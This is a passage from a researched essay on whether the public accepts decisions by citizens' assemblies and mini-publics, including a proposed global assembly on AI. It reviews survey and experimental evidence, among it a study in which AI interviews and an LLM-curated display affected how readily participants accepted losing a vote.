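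A forum was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to win support if it reached the conclusion the respondent wanted. It was about 2.5 points less likely to win support if it made the final decision than if it advised elected officials. Respondents also preferred large forums to small ones, members chosen by lottery to volunteers, and a 71% majority to a 52% one. They preferred forums that included politicians to those made up only of citizens. An assembly of 100 that narrowly approved a risky AI project would do poorly on several of these counts.

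### Advice, power and distrust

A drop of 2.5 points is modest, but Goldberg and Bächtiger's respondents were choosing between two forums. People are less enthusiastic when the alternative is an elected government. In the 15-country survey, support for having randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians averaged about 4.3 out of 10. About 18% of respondents gave the lowest score and 6% the highest. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, found a similar reluctance in California, Massachusetts and Oregon. A quarter of respondents trusted mini-publics to make decisions on behalf of the public, 39% did not, and the rest were unsure.

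Northern Ireland, where parties from two historically hostile communities share power, is an exception. Researchers found public support there for decisions by a citizens' assembly, even among people who disagreed with the decision itself. Support was lower among people with strong ideological views, and elected politicians opposed letting an assembly make such decisions.

Distrust of politicians is harder to study because researchers can't assign it at random. They measure it beforehand and check whether distrustful people respond differently, but these people may also differ in other ways, such as education or income. In Ireland, the gains in perceived legitimacy came mainly from respondents who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or less out of 10. Across the 15 countries, people with the worst opinion of political elites rated decision-making by lottery 2.7 points higher than those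 with the best opinion, after the researchers allowed for other characteristics.

Not everyone who is fed up with politicians wants an assembly to replace them. The disaffected Germans in Goldberg and Bächtiger's experiment objected less to binding forums than other people did, but most were indifferent to them. People dissatisfied with democracy rated citizen forums slightly lower overall than satisfied people did (4.16 against 4.36 out of 7), while people with populist attitudes rated them slightly higher than non-populists did.

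Telling non-participants more about how a mini-public works, including the features that matter most to theorists, may not win them over either. Már and Gastil randomly varied what 554 Californians read about one. Mentioning random selection, four days of discussion or independent experts made no clear difference to trust. Mentioning that the panel had heard advocates from both sides reduced trust slightly, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graham likewise found that it made no noticeable difference whether a description stressed an assembly's deliberation, its representativeness or both.

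### Can AI tools make losing easier to accept?

The losers in these experiments had not taken part in the imaginary process. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make people more accepting of a vote they had taken part in. They had 181 American online workers vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, about half had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions.

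After voting, about half of the participants explored a display of people who had given interviews. A language model had predicted how strongly each interviewee would support the proposal and picked out relevant experiences. These participants read and listened to extracts from at least three interviewees with contrasting views. Whether participants saw the display did not depend on whether they had been interviewed, so there were four groups: interview and display, interview only, display only, and neither. Everyone then saw a simulated result that went against their own vote.

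Among people who had not done the interview, the display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but the evidence for this effect was weaker. The display had no meaningful effect on support for the policies, so people seem to have thought better of the process while still disagreeing with the result.

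The display had a much smaller effect on trust among people who had done the interview, about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, it is a problem for plans to consult millions of people through chatbots. The interview made people feel more heard, but a long conversation might also raise expectations that a single global text cannot meet.

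Participants who didn't see the display got almost no explanation of the result. A page of written arguments might have helped them nearly as much, so the experiment doesn't show that AI was necessary. It also measured reactions straight after a vote with no real consequences.

### Who hears about an assembly, and does it change their minds?

An assembly can affect public opinion only if people know about it. Ireland's 2016–18 assembly, whose subjects included abortion, is probably one of the best known. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of it and about half could identify basic features of mini-publics, such as random selection.

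Oregon's ballot-measure panels, known as the Citizens' Initiative Review, have the unusual advantage that their statements reach voters in the official pamphlet. *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (Gastil, 2017) reports that over 40% of voters became familiar with the review in its first year. That year's panel opposed a measure for longer criminal sentences 21 to 3. In an experiment, reading the panel's statement doubled the number of voters who leaned against the measure, but the measure still passed. Two years later, a majority of voters had heard of the review, and about two-thirds of those who read the statements found them helpful, according to *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues). Gastil had proposed citizen review boards in a 2000 book, so he had a stake in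 their success, although he has also published less favorable results.

Some of those come from his 2018 experiments with Már. Oregonians who read only the official pamphlet supported a housing bond by 54% to 27%, while those who also read the panel's statement opposed it by 49% to 36%. Each group had only about 70 people. In California, people who read only the pamphlet opposed a rent-control measure by 40% to 28%, while those who read the panel's statement were almost evenly split. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In Massachusetts, the statement improved voters' knowledge of a measure on hospital staffing but didn't change how they planned to vote.

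Már and Gastil found no significant sign that the statements worked better on people who trusted mini-publics, although they could have missed a moderate difference because their samples were small. This is a problem for the idea that mini-publics work as trusted proxies. It is more encouraging for anyone who worries, as Lafont does, about blind deference, because readers influenced by a panel they don't trust are presumably responding to its facts and arguments.

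The Oregon and California panels both split 12 to 8, but the statements to voters left this out. If the public were evenly divided, a random panel of 20 would split at least that unevenly about half the time, so another panel might easily have pushed voters the other way. A global assembly that publishes its arguments should publish the vote with them.

A global assembly would find it much harder to reach readers than Oregon's did, because it could not post its report to everyone. It would depend on news organisations, governments, social media and chatbots to pass it on. Fewer readers would mean a smaller effect on public opinion. In Oregon, the group given the pamphlet and the statement was 18 points less supportive of the housing bond than the group given only the pamphlet. If only a third of the electorate read a statement with that effect, overall support would fall by about 6 points.

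### From national experiments to a global assembly on AI

These studies mostly asked people in rich democracies about assemblies of their compatriots. Germann and colleagues note earlier evidence that people think mini-public members are more like them than elected representatives are. An American might not feel that way about a global assembly of mostly foreigners. On AI, Americans in Anthropic's survey also trusted international bodies far less than independent experts.

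An assembly's subject may also reduce support. Goldberg and Bächtiger's respondents thought citizen forums were suited to climate change and foreign aid, less suited to refugees, and least suited to cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that people may doubt whether ordinary citizens can handle highly technical questions. If so, people would probably accept an assembly's judgement about how much risk to take with AI more readily than its ruling on whether a particular model was safe.

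Some evidence comes from outside the established democracies. Paulis's *Are Deliberative Mini-Publics Attractive Only to Citizens Living in Consolidated Democracies?* compares six European countries with India, Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, a group that includes systems with authoritarian legacies. In both regions, people who wanted less conflict and more deliberation in politics were more supportive of mini-publics. But distrust of institutions increased support in Europe, whereas trust increased it in Asia.

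Landemore and Tang want a global assembly that is independent of governments, which should appeal to distrustful Europeans. In the Asian countries Paulis studied, people who trust their institutions might prefer an assembly those institutions had endorsed. None of the ten countries is a one-party state like China, whose public would matter greatly to any agreement on the pace of AI.

Researchers could test this directly by describing an assembly on AI and randomly varying whether it was national or global, whether it advised or decided, and whether it paused AI development or let it continue. They could run the same experiment in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, and look mainly at people who disliked the result. They would have to interpret the Chinese answers cautiously, since respondents might not feel free to criticise an assembly their government had approved. People's answers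 about an imaginary pause might also change once a real one delayed a medicine or put them out of work.

A referendum was the most accepted procedure in the Irish experiment, but the world as a whole cannot hold one. National referendums could follow a global assembly, but countries might vote in opposite directions, and some governments would not hold a free vote.

### Why acceptance doesn't create a right to decide

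If future surveys found 80% of people in every country willing to accept a global assembly's decision on AI, governments would find it harder to defy the assembly. An agreement based on its report would also be more likely to last, but public acceptance would not give the assembly the right to decide.

In their experiment, Fulay and colleagues fixed the results in advance and chose which profiles to display so that the crowd appeared to agree with the results. This was a reasonable way to make sure everyone lost, but it meant that the display increased people's trust in a majority the researchers had arranged. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, then decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. Another, who had not seen the display, more accurately called the system "rigged". A developer could use similar tools to win acceptance for a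 decision that ignored what people had said.

Acceptance also depends on things that have little to do with authority. If acceptance were enough to create a right to decide, an assembly would have authority over people who liked its answer but not over their neighbours who didn't. And a court can have the right to protect an unpopular minority even if most of the public resents the ruling.

If people had examined how an assembly worked, read the case against its conclusions and still thought it fair, their acceptance would be some evidence that it deserved their respect. But most people in these experiments had read only a short description of an assembly.
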